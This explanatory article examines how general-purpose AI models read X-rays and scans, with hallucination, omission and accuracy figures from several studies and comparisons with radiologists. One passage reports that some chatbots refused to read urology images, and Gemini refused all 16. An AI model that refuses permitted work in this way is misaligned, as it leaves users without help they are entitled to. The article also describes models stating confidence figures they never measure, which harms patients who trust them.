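# Can general-purpose AI models be trusted to read medical images?

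## What happens when a general-purpose model is given an X-ray?

A general-purpose model is a large language model (a program that generates text) that also accepts images and is trained for many tasks, not specifically for diagnosis. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all run on such models. A user can attach a chest X-ray to a message, ask what it shows, and get back several paragraphs that look much like a radiologist's report. Researchers use the wider term vision-language model for any model that takes images and text together and answers in text, including models trained specifically on medical images.

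ChatGPT's paying users could first attach images in October 2023, according to *GPT-4 Vision* (Javan, Kim and Mostaghni, 2024). Javan and colleagues tried the feature on radiology images saved as JPEG and PNG files. The model missed a foot fracture until they marked the spot with an arrow, and then it gave a satisfactory answer. On a chest CT scan, it reported a hazy area in both lungs when there was one in only one lung. Javan and colleagues presented these results as anecdotes, and developers have since replaced that model several times, but the basic procedure is still to put in a picture and get generated text back.

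### Who uploads medical images

Many people ask chatbots about their health, but few surveys cover medical images separately. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June, found that 34% use chatbots for health, including 25% who want to know what is causing their symptoms and 20% who want help with lab results.

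KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 US adults in February and March and found a similar share, 32%. Of those users, 41% had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes, or 13% of all adults. One reason is that test results arrived before users could discuss them with a provider, which 28% of users said mattered a lot. Of the people who asked about their physical health, 58% later followed up with a doctor.

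Tebra, which sells software to medical practices, surveyed 803 US adults in February 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Types of Sensitive Health Data US Adults Upload to ChatGPT, Feb 2026* (2026). EMARKETER's *Consumers turn to ChatGPT for health advice, but trust remains nascent* gives the survey's figure for uploading "prescription information, medical histories, or X-ray and skin images" as 11%, so the share for X-rays alone is unclear. *People are uploading their medical records to AI chatbots* (2025), a New York Times article reprinted by The Star, reports that more than a dozen people said they had given chatbots such material, including medical images.

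Clinicians use the same products, though not necessarily to read scans. OpenAI says millions of them use ChatGPT every week, more than twice as many as a year earlier, Optometry Times (2026) reported in April. In an American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,700 physicians in early 2026, 81% used AI at work, mostly to document care and summarise research (Fierce Healthcare, *AMA: Physicians' use of AI doubled from 2023 to 2026*). Nearly half strongly opposed patients using AI to interpret radiology or pathology results (American Medical Association, *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*).

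### From the file to the written report

Suppose a patient downloads a chest X-ray from a hospital portal, uploads it to a general-purpose model and asks what is wrong. The X-ray is normal, but the reply describes a small pneumothorax on the right, meaning that air has got between the lung and the chest wall and part of the lung has collapsed. The reply gives a confidence of 95%.

The X-ray changes before the model processes it. Hospitals store X-rays in a format called DICOM, which keeps the pixels together with the date, the view and the physical size of each pixel. OpenAI's developer documentation lists only PNG, JPEG, WEBP and non-animated GIF as accepted image types, and Anthropic lists the same four for Claude, so someone has to convert the X-ray or photograph it on a screen. A digital X-ray commonly records thousands of shades of grey, while an ordinary JPEG can store only 256. OpenAI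 also notes that the model doesn't process file names or metadata, so the user has to type in the date or the view if it doesn't appear in the picture.

Next, the software may shrink the image. How much it shrinks depends on the model and the setting, and the differences are large. Take a square film of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels:

| Model and setting | Size after resizing | Share of pixels left |
|---|---|---|
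| GPT-4o, "high" | 768 × 768 | 14% |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | 1,600 × 1,600 | 61% |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 2,048 × 2,048 | 100% |

These figures follow from OpenAI's published rules for software developers. A study that goes through the ChatGPT app may not get the same settings. Other companies set their own limits. In an example from Anthropic, a scanned page of 1,075 by 1,520 pixels is reduced to 924 by 1,307 on some Claude models.

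Resizing can matter a good deal for a pneumothorax, because the main sign is often a thin white line where the edge of the lung has come away from the chest wall. If the film covers 43 centimetres of the patient, each pixel of the original spans about a fifth of a millimetre. After GPT-4o's resizing, each pixel spans more than half a millimetre, and a faint line can blur into its surroundings. Newer models have largely removed this problem, which is one reason to be careful with results from older ones.

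The software then divides the picture into small squares called patches. OpenAI's newer models use patches of 32 by 32 pixels, so the full film needs 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches and the 1,600-pixel version needs 50 × 50 = 2,500. Anthropic uses patches of 28 by 28 pixels and calls each one a visual token. Tokens are the units of a language model's input and output; in text, each is a word or part of a word. Google's *Media resolution* gives a maximum of 1,120 tokens per image at the "high" setting, which Google recommends for most image analysis.

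Each patch has to become something that a language model can compute with, namely a vector, or list of numbers. A colour patch of 32 by 32 pixels holds 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 brightness values. In the standard published design, the network multiplies these values by a table of weights that it learned in training and adds a second vector that encodes where in the picture the patch lay:

vector for patch *i* = *W* × (pixel values of patch *i*) + (position of patch *i*)

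Further layers combine information across patches, so the vector for a patch at the top of the right lung also reflects the ribs around it and the left lung. Engineers call this part of the network the vision encoder.

The developer still has to connect the vision encoder to language. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, a paper by Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues from the radiology software company Harrison.ai, describes the usual method. Developers first train the encoder on pairs of images and texts, adjusting its weights until the vector for each image is close to the vector for its own text and far from the vectors for other texts. Then they join the encoder to a language model and train the two together on questions and answers about images. The big developers of general-purpose models don't publish the full details of their current models, which may well differ from this method in places.

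The language model now has one long sequence in front of it, made up of the vectors for the film and the vectors for the patient's question. From this sequence it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation. If *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on are the successive tokens of the report, then:

P(report) = P(*w*₁ | image, question) × P(*w*₂ | image, question, *w*₁) × P(*w*₃ | image, question, *w*₁, *w*₂) × …

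Every term in this product depends on the image, but also on the question, the words already written and what the model learned about how radiology reports are usually worded. "Pneumothorax" can get a high probability because the patches contain a thin white line, or because the word so often follows "small right apical" in reports. The patient would read the same sentence in both cases. Once the word is written, it affects every later step, so the model is likely to go on to describe the size of the collapse and advise a trip to the emergency department.

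The model also usually chooses each token partly at random, so the same film submitted twice can get two different readings. Javan and colleagues warned in 2024 that regenerating their examples would give different results.

The model normally generates the "95% confident" at the end of the report the same way it generates the rest of the text, without measuring the chance of a pneumothorax. It does compute probabilities, but they are for the next token, and the chat window doesn't normally display them. Researchers who want a confidence rating often just ask the model for one. In RadLE 2.0, a radiology test from Ashoka University in India, each model has to rate its confidence in its own answers from 0 to 4, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Such ratings could still be informative, but someone has to check them against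 the right answers to find out.

Sometimes the model refuses to read the image. *An Exploratory Study*, a urology paper, tested four chatbots on 16 images in May 2025. ChatGPT and Grok produced an answer for every image, Copilot refused four, and Gemini refused all 16. The paper attributes the refusals to the companies' content policies and warns that the products change often.

### How a purpose-built system differs

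A purpose-built system is software that a developer has trained and validated for a defined medical imaging task, such as finding a pneumothorax on a frontal chest film. The developer collects many films, has experts label each one as showing the condition or not, and adjusts the network until its output matches the labels. The output is typically a score between 0 and 1, without any accompanying text.

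Someone then has to choose a threshold. A film that scores 0.37 triggers no alarm at a threshold of 0.5, but it does at 0.3. Lowering the threshold catches more real cases but also raises more false alarms. The developer can measure both effects on films the system has never processed, so a hospital can find out how the system performs at the setting it will use. A chatbot has no comparable setting. The patient could ask it to be more careful, but nobody has measured in advance how that instruction changes the error rate.

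This control also limits what the software can detect. Software that detects only pneumothorax will not report a broken rib on the same film. Mall and colleagues write that Harrison.ai's current products identify a predefined set of findings with very high accuracy (the company is describing its own products) but help with only one part of a radiologist's work. The company's newer model, Harrison.Rad 1.5, falls between these products and general-purpose models. It is a vision-language model that writes reports and answers questions, but Harrison.ai trained it on about 6.5 million radiology studies. No regulator has cleared it for clinical use.

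### What a single picture leaves out

A radiologist has more to work with than the chatbot received. The workstation shows the X-ray at full resolution and in its full range of greys, and the radiologist can zoom in on the top of the lung and adjust the contrast until a faint line stands out or turns out to be a fold of skin. The radiologist often has a second view from the side, too. A CT scan consists of hundreds of slices, which the radiologist scrolls through at one contrast setting for the lungs and another for bone, while a screenshot keeps only one slice at one setting.

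Earlier scans and the clinical question matter too. A line that was already there three years ago, in a patient who felt well, calls for a different report from a line that is new today. A pneumothorax is much more likely in a tall young man with sudden chest pain than in someone having a routine check before an operation. Mall and colleagues count combining the image with the patient's history and earlier examinations as part of reporting.

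Some of the gap comes from how people use chatbots and could be closed. OpenAI accepts up to 1,500 images in one request, enough for many whole CT scans, and a user can type in the history or attach an earlier image. However, OpenAI warns against using its models to interpret specialised scans, and most patients probably won't provide all this material. Many studies also supply a single image with little or no history, so their results may not carry over to a model that has the patient's whole file.

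### Terms for the errors

Deciding whether the patient's report is wrong requires a reference standard, the diagnosis or expert reading that a study treats as correct. It could be the original radiologist's report, the agreed view of several radiologists or a CT scan from the same day. The choice affects the results. If the standard is a report by one radiologist who overlooked a small pneumothorax, the study will mark a model wrong for correctly reporting it.

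Here the film is normal, so the pneumothorax is a fabrication, a reported finding that is not in the image. An omission is the opposite error, a failure to report a finding that is in the image. The model would have made this error if the film had shown a collapsed lung and it had written "the lungs are clear". Hallucination is broader than fabrication and covers any content in a reading that the image does not support, such as the wrong side or size for a real pneumothorax. Some researchers also count omissions as hallucinations, which makes their hallucination rates hard to compare with those of other researchers.

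Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it passes as healthy. If 50 of 1,000 films show a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), a model that flags 45 of them has a sensitivity of 90%. If it also passes 855 of the 950 normal films, its specificity is 90% too. But it has raised 95 false alarms and only 45 true ones, so about two in three of the patients it flags do not have a collapsed lung. Overall accuracy can mislead even more. A program that reported "no pneumothorax" for every film would be right 95% of the time and would miss every patient who needed treatment.

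A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The patient's report alone can't show this, because even a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong in 5 of every 100 answers that it labels "95% confident". A researcher has to collect many such answers and count how many are right. If only 60 in 100 are right, the model is overconfident, and a patient who reads "95%" should take it as something closer to 60%.

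## How often do the models report findings that are not there, or miss ones that are?

The chance that a model will invent a finding, like the pneumothorax in the patient's report, depends on the model, the film and the question. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) asked six models three questions about each of 856 chest X-rays, which produced 15,408 outputs. The share of outputs with at least one error ranged from 61.9% to 82.3% across the models. These errors include both fabrications and omissions, though Wang and Li call them all hallucinations.

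These rates are very high, partly because of how Wang and Li designed the test. Newer models make far fewer errors on simple yes/no questions, though most still report findings on many images that have none.

### How HalluCXR counts errors

The films come from 220 patients at one institution. Wang and Li chose 153 normal films, 212 with one finding, 241 with two or three, and 250 with four or more. For their reference standard, a program extracted labels for 12 kinds of abnormality from the radiologists' reports.

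GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash are commercial general-purpose models. InternVL2, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL are small open models, which anyone can download and run. BiomedCLIP scores how well the image matches the name of each possible finding and lists those that score at least 0.5, rather than writing its own text.

One question asked the model to describe all visible findings, with their location and severity. Another asked whether there was evidence of one named finding, yes or no. The last asked for a differential diagnosis, which is a list of the conditions that could explain the image. Wang and Li sorted the errors into eight types:

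| Type | Meaning | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Reporting a finding that the reference standard lacks | 50.3% |
| Omission | Failing to report a finding in the reference standard | 30.2% |
| Reasoning error | Drawing a wrong clinical conclusion | 6.5% |
| Severity distortion | Overstating or understating how serious a finding is | 4.2% |
| Invented detail | Adding specifics that have no basis | 2.9% |
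| Spatial error | Putting a finding on the wrong side or in the wrong place | 2.9% |
| Template text | Giving a generic report | 2.7% |
| Self-contradiction | Making statements that conflict | 0.3% |

A keyword program searched every output for the names of findings, ignored negated ones ("no evidence of pneumothorax"), and compared the rest with the labels. The range of 61.9% to 82.3% comes from this program, which can detect only fabrications and omissions.

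To identify the other types, Wang and Li had Gemini read the outputs of five models together with the labels and the radiologist's report. Gemini also graded each error from 1 to 3, where 3 means the error could lead to the wrong treatment or a missed finding. GPT-5.1 was a second judge on a sample. To keep GPT-5.1 from grading itself, Wang and Li used only the keyword program to check its outputs, so the six smaller types in the table include none of its errors.

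### Normal films, common findings and rare ones

The keyword program found errors in these shares of outputs:

| Model | All outputs | Normal films only | Yes/no question | Description | Differential diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 61.9% | 7.6% | 27.6% | 79.1% | 79.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 67.1% | 69.3% | 20.9% | 81.7% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.1% | 54.0% | 29.8% | 86.9% | 96.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.2% | 89.1% | 20.8% | 95.7% | 97.2% |
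| InternVL2 | 76.6% | 70.8% | 33.9% | 97.2% | 98.6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 82.3% | 43.4% | 65.0% | 83.2% | 98.8% |

A normal film has no findings to miss, so every error in the "normal films" column is a fabrication. GPT-5.1 fabricated a finding in more than half of its outputs on normal films, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in almost nine out of ten. BiomedCLIP did so in only 7.6%, but it also missed many findings, and omissions made up 57.6% of its errors.

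A fabricated finding on a normal film can harm a patient. Wang and Li give the example of a doctor who puts a chest tube into a healthy patient because a model reported a pneumothorax that isn't there. They conclude that errors are most severe on normal films, where 51.9% got the top severity grade, against 27.4% to 43.8% on films with findings. But when measured by the share of outputs with at least one severe error, Gemini 3 Flash was the only model that did worst on normal films.

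Together, the six models most often fabricated common findings: lung opacity (a hazy or white area in the lung, 29.6%), pleural effusion (fluid around the lung, 28.2%) and an enlarged heart (24.1%). They most often missed rare findings, with omission rates of 79.8% for a widened middle section of the chest, 75.0% for fractures and 71.2% for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Wang and Li attribute this pattern to the training data, an explanation that fits the models' tendency to generate phrases that are common in reports.

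The figures for rare findings are uncertain because only 21 of the films had a confirmed pneumothorax and 18 a fracture. The rates also pool all six models, so GPT-5.1 may have missed a much smaller or larger share than 71.2%.

### How the question changes the rate

GPT-5.1 made errors in 29.8% of its yes/no answers, 86.9% of its descriptions and 96.5% of its differential diagnoses. Much of this gap is simple arithmetic. A yes/no answer concerns one finding, while a description can go wrong on any of 12. Suppose a model judges each finding separately and is right 90% of the time. The chance that it gets all 12 right is

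0.9¹² ≈ 0.28

so about 72% of its descriptions would contain an error. By the same formula, GPT-5.1's rate of 86.9% corresponds to being right about roughly 84% of individual findings. Real errors tend to come in clusters, so this is only a rough guide, but a model can be wrong somewhere in most of its reports and still be right about most findings.

In a differential diagnosis, a doctor who sees a hazy patch might list pneumonia, fluid and a tumour while expecting only one of them to be there. The keyword program would count each extra candidate as a fabrication, so even a good differential diagnosis could fail this test. Wang and Li acknowledge that the question may encourage speculation, particularly on normal films.

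But speculation can't explain all the fabrications. Each model answered each question once per film, so GPT-5.1's 54.0% on normal films is the average of its rates for the three questions. Even if all its differential diagnoses on these films counted as errors, 31% of its other answers would still have contained a fabrication. For Gemini 3 Flash, the same calculation gives 84%.

The yes/no results can mislead in the other direction. "Yes" was the right answer to 79% of these questions, so a program that always answered "yes" would be wrong only 21% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash (20.8%) and LLaVA-NeXT (20.9%) had the lowest error rates because they nearly always answered "yes". Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, corrects for this by scoring any program that always gives the same answer at 50%. LLaVA-NeXT scored 50.0%, Gemini 3 Flash 52.7% and GPT-5.1 74.2%. GPT-5.1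 was therefore much better than Gemini 3 Flash at distinguishing films with a finding from films without it, despite its higher error rate.

### Weaknesses of the test

The biggest weakness is probably the labels, which can be wrong if a radiologist left a minor abnormality out of the report or the program misread the report. Wang and Li allowed for findings that the labels mark as uncertain, and treating these as absent would raise the error rates by only 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points. But that check doesn't account for findings missing from the report.

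Radiologists' reports contain errors too. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three thoracic radiologists rated the original reports on 478 emergency patients without knowing who or what had written them. In 13.9% of the ratings, they judged that the report had an unacceptable and clinically significant miss.

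Some films may have no clear right answer. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) compares Gemini 3 Pro and three radiologists with the majority view of five other radiologists. On films where only three of the five agreed, neither the model nor the three radiologists scored above 0.80 out of 1 on any measure. A model's error rate therefore depends partly on how many debatable films the researchers include.

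Wang and Li checked their method against 250 human annotations, but the annotators were two of the study's co-authors, who have training in clinical informatics and are not described as radiologists. They judged 97.6% of the outputs that the keyword program flagged to be real errors, and the program caught 94.3% of the errors that they found. This is good evidence that the program detects what it should in the text, but it does not independently check whether the labels match the films.

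Gemini's severity grades are much weaker evidence. In a sample of 210 outputs, Gemini flagged 34 of the 38 that the annotators considered free of errors. Its severity grades were within one step of the annotators' 97.1% of the time, but on a three-step scale, grades differ by more than one step only when one is a 1 and the other is a 3. The two detection methods also gave conflicting results on normal films, where the keyword program found errors of any kind in 7.6% of BiomedCLIP's outputs and Gemini found severe errors in 32.8%. There is therefore good reason to be cautious about Wang and Li's estimate that 36.4% to 80.2% of outputs contain a severe error.

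Wang and Li compressed the open models to 4 bits per weight, which can make a model less accurate. These models are also far smaller than the ones behind ChatGPT or Gemini, so the top of the range, 82.3%, is a poor guide to what a patient would get from a chatbot. The results for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash don't have these limitations, but OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

### When radiologists check the outputs

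In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues (2026) at University Hospital Aachen tested seven models on 180 images, split equally between X-rays, CT and MRI. Between December 2024 and March 2025, they asked each model for the most likely diagnosis, once with the image alone and once with the patient's age, sex and main complaint added. Two board-certified radiologists checked the answers for hallucinations.

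The radiologists counted a hallucination if the model reported a finding that was clearly absent from the image, or if it got the type of scan or the body part wrong. They didn't count omissions. Even so, 74.4% of the 2,520 outputs contained a hallucination. Gemini 2.0 had the lowest rate at 51.7%, followed by ChatGPT-4o at 72.8%. The rate was 78.3% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 82.8% for Perplexity AI. Nearly all of these errors were invented findings, since the models mistook the scan type or body part in only 4.6% of outputs. By the study's counts, the hallucination rate was 81.4% without the patient details and 67.4% with them.

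Some of these fabrications may occur because the models were asked for a diagnosis, and they gave the right one only 17.3% of the time. A model that names the wrong disease is likely to describe the signs of that disease too. The radiologists judged 70.2% of the descriptions plausible for the model's diagnosis, whether or not the signs were in the image. For Gemini 2.0, the figure was 95.6%. The text is usually consistent with itself, so a reader who doesn't check the image would have trouble spotting the fabrications.

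Some false findings are misreadings of something that is in the image. *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-5 in Detecting and Localizing Acute Ischemic Stroke* describes 18 false alarms on brain MRI scans. GPT-5 repeatedly mistook artefacts near the back of the brain, caused by pulsation and magnetic distortion, for fresh strokes. It had only one kind of MRI image, and radiologists normally use a second kind to rule out such false signals.

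In *Assessing GPT-4 multimodal performance in radiological image analysis*, Brin, Sorin and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4V named a pathology that wasn't there on 101 of 216 emergency images (46.8%). The rate was 19.6% for X-rays and 60.6% for ultrasound. The overall figure is older and now mainly of historical interest.

### Models that miss more than they invent

*Limitations in Chest X-Ray Interpretation by Vision-Capable Large Language Models* (2026), a study from Taiwan, found that general-purpose models erred towards missing findings, whereas HalluCXR could give the impression that they nearly always err towards reporting ones that are not there. The Taiwanese study gave four models from June 2024 a set of 247 chest films with no clinical information and only the prompt "Please describe the image." Two lung specialists had picked films with obvious, typical findings and left out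 any on which they disagreed even slightly.

The models did well on the 30 normal films. GPT-4o called all 30 normal, compared with 29 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 28 for Gemini 1.0 and 24 for GPT-4 Turbo. But on the 217 films with a finding or a medical device, GPT-4o was fully correct on only 26 (12%) and partly correct on another 44. It didn't mention the main finding on 68%. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best but still missed the main finding on 55%, while GPT-4 Turbo missed it on 82%.

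The four models detected large, high-contrast objects most easily, and together they mentioned the pacemaker in 98.3% of cases. They detected a single tumour in 10.2% of cases and never detected a hiatal hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest. They detected fluid around the lung in 47.5% of cases when there was a massive amount and in 5.0% when there was very little.

Using a neutral prompt rather than asking for abnormalities probably explains some of the difference from HalluCXR. The scoring also matters, because the specialists graded whether the model had found the main abnormality. A model could therefore add an invented finding to an abnormal film and still get full marks.

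Models can also differ this much when the films and the wording are the same. Haupt, Bischoff and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs*, tested three commercial models in March and April 2026. For each of three conditions they used 1,500 films, half of them positive, and asked the model to answer "present" or "absent". The results for pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) and pleural effusion were:

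| Model | Oedema: cases missed | Oedema: false alarms | Effusion: cases missed | Effusion: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.7% | 2.3% or less | 57.6% | 2.3% or less |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.4% | 53.9% | 60.4% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.7% | 75.9% | 32.7% | 19.6% |

GPT-5.4 missed nearly every case of oedema, and Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely reported oedema on three out of four films without it, so neither would be much use for detecting it. Whether a model over-reports or misses findings can also depend on the finding. Claude Opus 4.5 over-reported oedema but missed most effusions. These labels come from radiologists' reports too, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but label errors can't explain why three models gave such different answers about the same films.

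### The newest models

In the most recent study, *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (November 2026), Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues tested nine commercial models on colonoscopy images, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound, MRI and CT. Each model answered a yes/no question about each image, such as "Is there a polyp in this image?" The table gives the share of 288 lesion-free images on which each model reported a finding, and the share of 438 images with a lesion on which it did not answer correctly.

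| Model | Finding reported on lesion-free images | Wrong on images with a lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.0% | 12.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.7% | 13.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 23.3% | 14.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 23.6% | 13.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 25.7% | 17.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.7% | 15.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.8% | 11.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27.8% | 13.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30.9% | 11.2% |

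These models are far more balanced than the ones that Haupt and colleagues tested, although the images are different. Gemini 4 Argon raises less than half as many false alarms as most of the others, with a similar error rate on lesions. The other models still typically raise a false alarm on about one in four lesion-free images, which would be a serious problem when screening healthy people.

On 26 of the 288 images counted as lesion-free, at least seven of the nine models reported a finding, and Gurram and colleagues accept that some of these apparent false alarms may be correct. If all 26 images were abnormal, GPT-6.1 Sol would still have reported a finding on at least 63 of the other 262, or 24%.

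The test was also easier than ordinary practice in some ways, because Gurram and colleagues left out very small lesions and diffuse chest findings. On frames from ordinary colonoscopy videos, the three models they tested (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon) said there was no polyp or declined to decide in 29% to 36% of the frames that showed one.

Pneumothorax is still difficult for models to detect. Gemini 4 Argon found it on 30 of 48 films, but it was given copies only 256 pixels across, small enough to blur a thin line at the edge of the lung.

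Small open models can do much worse. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*, tested several of them on 432 films with a pneumothorax, about 20 times as many as in HalluCXR. Lingshu found 67% and MedGemma 38%, while HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL found none. The latter two also missed the pneumothorax in all 432 films from another collection, in which a radiologist had outlined the collapsed area. These included the 144 films with the largest collapsed areas.

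To look for a cause of this failure, Kale and Bajwa tried rewording the question, using full-resolution films and choosing films with no other finding, but Qwen2.5-VL still found nothing. A version about ten times larger found only 19 of 432 cases. They ran that version in compressed form, but compression is unlikely to be the cause because the model detected some other findings normally.

Their results also don't fit the pattern of models over-reporting common findings and missing rare ones. Qwen2.5-VL missed all 432 pleural effusions, although pleural effusion was among the findings that the HalluCXR models fabricated most. MedGemma, which had the best overall accuracy, wrongly reported atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue, on about 68% of the films without it. The tendency to over-report common findings may hold on average across the HalluCXR models, but it can't be used to predict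 how a particular model will handle a particular finding.

### Why the rates cannot be averaged

It would be convenient to combine these studies into one hallucination rate. The trouble is that they count different things:

| Study | What counts as an error | Are omissions included? | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Li | Any mismatch with the labels in an output | Yes | 61.9–82.3% |
| Von der Stück and colleagues | An absent finding, or the wrong scan type or body part | No | 51.7–82.8% |
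| Brin and colleagues | A pathology that isn't there | No | 46.8% |
| Gurram and colleagues | Reporting a finding on a lesion-free image | No | 9.0–30.9% |
| Lim and colleagues | Information that no single frontal film could provide | No | 0.3–17.4% |

Lim and colleagues, who tested five models built for medical images, use the narrowest definition of hallucination. When one model, MedVersa, reported a pneumothorax that the patient didn't have, they classed this as a false positive, not a hallucination. They did count it as a hallucination when another model, Lingshu, compared the film with an earlier one it had never received. The invented pneumothorax would also have counted under von der Stück and colleagues' definition. Comparing a rate of 0.3% from one study with 74.4% from another therefore can't show which models are safer.

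A model's overall error rate also depends on the mix of normal and abnormal films, even within one study. Only 18% of the HalluCXR films are normal. If a clinic used the same models on films of which 80% were normal, and their error rates on normal and abnormal films stayed the same, BiomedCLIP's overall rate would fall from 62% to 21%, while Gemini 3 Flash's would rise from 71% to 85%. For a patient with a possible pneumothorax, the more useful figures are how often a given model misses a pneumothorax and how often it reports one on a film without it, when asked in the same way.

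## How do their diagnoses compare with those of radiologists?

Radiologists also miss findings and sometimes report ones that aren't there, so a model's error rate is hard to judge unless radiologists have read the same images. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) compared radiologists and models on 50 difficult cases. Four board-certified radiologists averaged 83% and four trainees 45%. The best of five general-purpose models, GPT-5, scored 30%.

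Two months later, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51% on the same cases. The gap with radiologists was closing quickly on this test, but its measured size depends heavily on which cases researchers choose and how they ask about them.

### Radiology's Last Exam

Radiologists and trainees at several institutions contributed cases, and two experienced radiologists picked 24 CT images, 13 MRI images and 13 X-rays. They wanted complex cases of the kind that come up in practice or board exams, and each had to have one clear diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone. Datta and colleagues keep the images private so that developers can't train models on them.

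Every reader had to name the single most specific diagnosis. The researchers instructed the models to give no explanation and express no uncertainty. In August 2025, they put each case to each model three times through its public website, with reasoning mode on, so the model generated intermediate text before answering. Experts marked the answers blind, giving 1 point for an exact match and half a point for a partly correct answer.

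| Reader | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Board-certified radiologists | 83% | 75–90% |
| Radiology trainees | 45% | 39–52% |
| GPT-5 | 30% | 20–42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 19–39% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% | 14–33% |
| Grok-4 | 12% | 6–19% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% | 0–3% |

The radiologists' 83% doesn't measure their everyday accuracy. They had no patient history or earlier scans, which made the task harder than their normal work. But two radiologists had already judged each image sufficient for a diagnosis, so the test left out cases that would have stumped most experts.

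More reasoning hardly improved GPT-5's score. Through OpenAI's API, it scored 25% at low and medium reasoning effort and 26% at high effort, while the average response time rose from 10 seconds to 66. Longer reasoning may help little if the model misread the image at the start.

Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues repeated the test in November and reported the results in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025). Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51% in one run through Google's web interface. Three more runs through the developer interface gave 59%, 52% and 60%, an average of 57%. In a case of acute appendicitis that it solved, the model located the swollen appendix and ruled out several similar-looking conditions. GPT-5 had gone back and forth between Crohn disease and a bowel that had folded into itself.

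The claim that Gemini 3.0 Pro has passed the trainees is less secure than the title suggests. Datta and colleagues also give the trainees' scores by type of scan, and these are 57% for CT, 58% for MRI and 53% for X-rays. Weighted by the number of cases, they come to

(24 × 57% + 13 × 58% + 13 × 53%) / 50 ≈ 56%

which does not fit the reported 45%. GPT-5's scores by scan type do match its total. If 56% is the right figure for the trainees, Gemini 3.0 Pro was somewhat below them on the web and about level with them through the developer interface. With only four trainees and 50 cases, the comparison would be rough in any event.

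### How the reasoning goes wrong

Datta and colleagues also read the intermediate text that the models had generated and sorted the errors into types. Their examples all come from GPT-5:

| Type of error | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual: under-detection | The model misses a visible finding | It missed a ureterocele, where the lower end of the tube from the kidney balloons into the bladder |
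| Perceptual: over-detection | The model reports a finding that isn't there | On the same image, it reported many cysts in normal kidneys and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease |
| Perceptual: mislocalisation | The model puts a real finding in the wrong place | It found a cyst in the chest but failed to place it in the right atrium of the heart |
| Interpretive: misinterpretation | The model notices a finding but explains it wrongly | It noticed a raised collarbone but diagnosed a dislocated shoulder, when the dislocation was in the joint at the end of the collarbone |
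| Interpretive: premature closure | The model settles on a diagnosis too early | It diagnosed damage to the brainstem from that region alone, when the patient had Joubert syndrome, a malformation present from birth |
| Communication: mismatch | The conclusion contradicts the findings | It described overinflated lungs and an unusually slender heart, then called the chest X-ray normal |

Under-detection is the same as omission, and over-detection is the same as fabrication. The other types matter because a study that only checks for the names of findings would miss most of them. For example, a keyword program would give full marks for the raised collarbone.

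The researchers also describe four patterns that resemble human biases. One is anchoring, or sticking with a first impression. GPT-5 started from the idea that both of a patient's hips were displaced, briefly recognised that part of one thigh bone had not developed properly, and then went back to a diagnosis of hip dysplasia. In another case, GPT-5 identified two abnormal connections between bones in a foot but named only one, probably because the prompt required a single diagnosis.

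Datta and colleagues say that perceptual errors, especially under-detection, are common, but they don't count how often each type occurred. The model also generates the intermediate text, which may not match the computation that led to the diagnosis. The categories are most useful as a list of errors to check for.

### Cases chosen to defeat the models

Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (*ClinEdge*, October 2026) tested newer models on 32 real patient cases, most of them X-rays of bones and joints with a short history. They gave each case once to seven systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Microsoft Copilot. Of the 224 answers, 47 passed (21%). The top scorers, Copilot and the Indian model Sarvam 105B, passed 8 cases each, while ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and DeepSeek Vision passed 5. These differences are too small to rank the systems.

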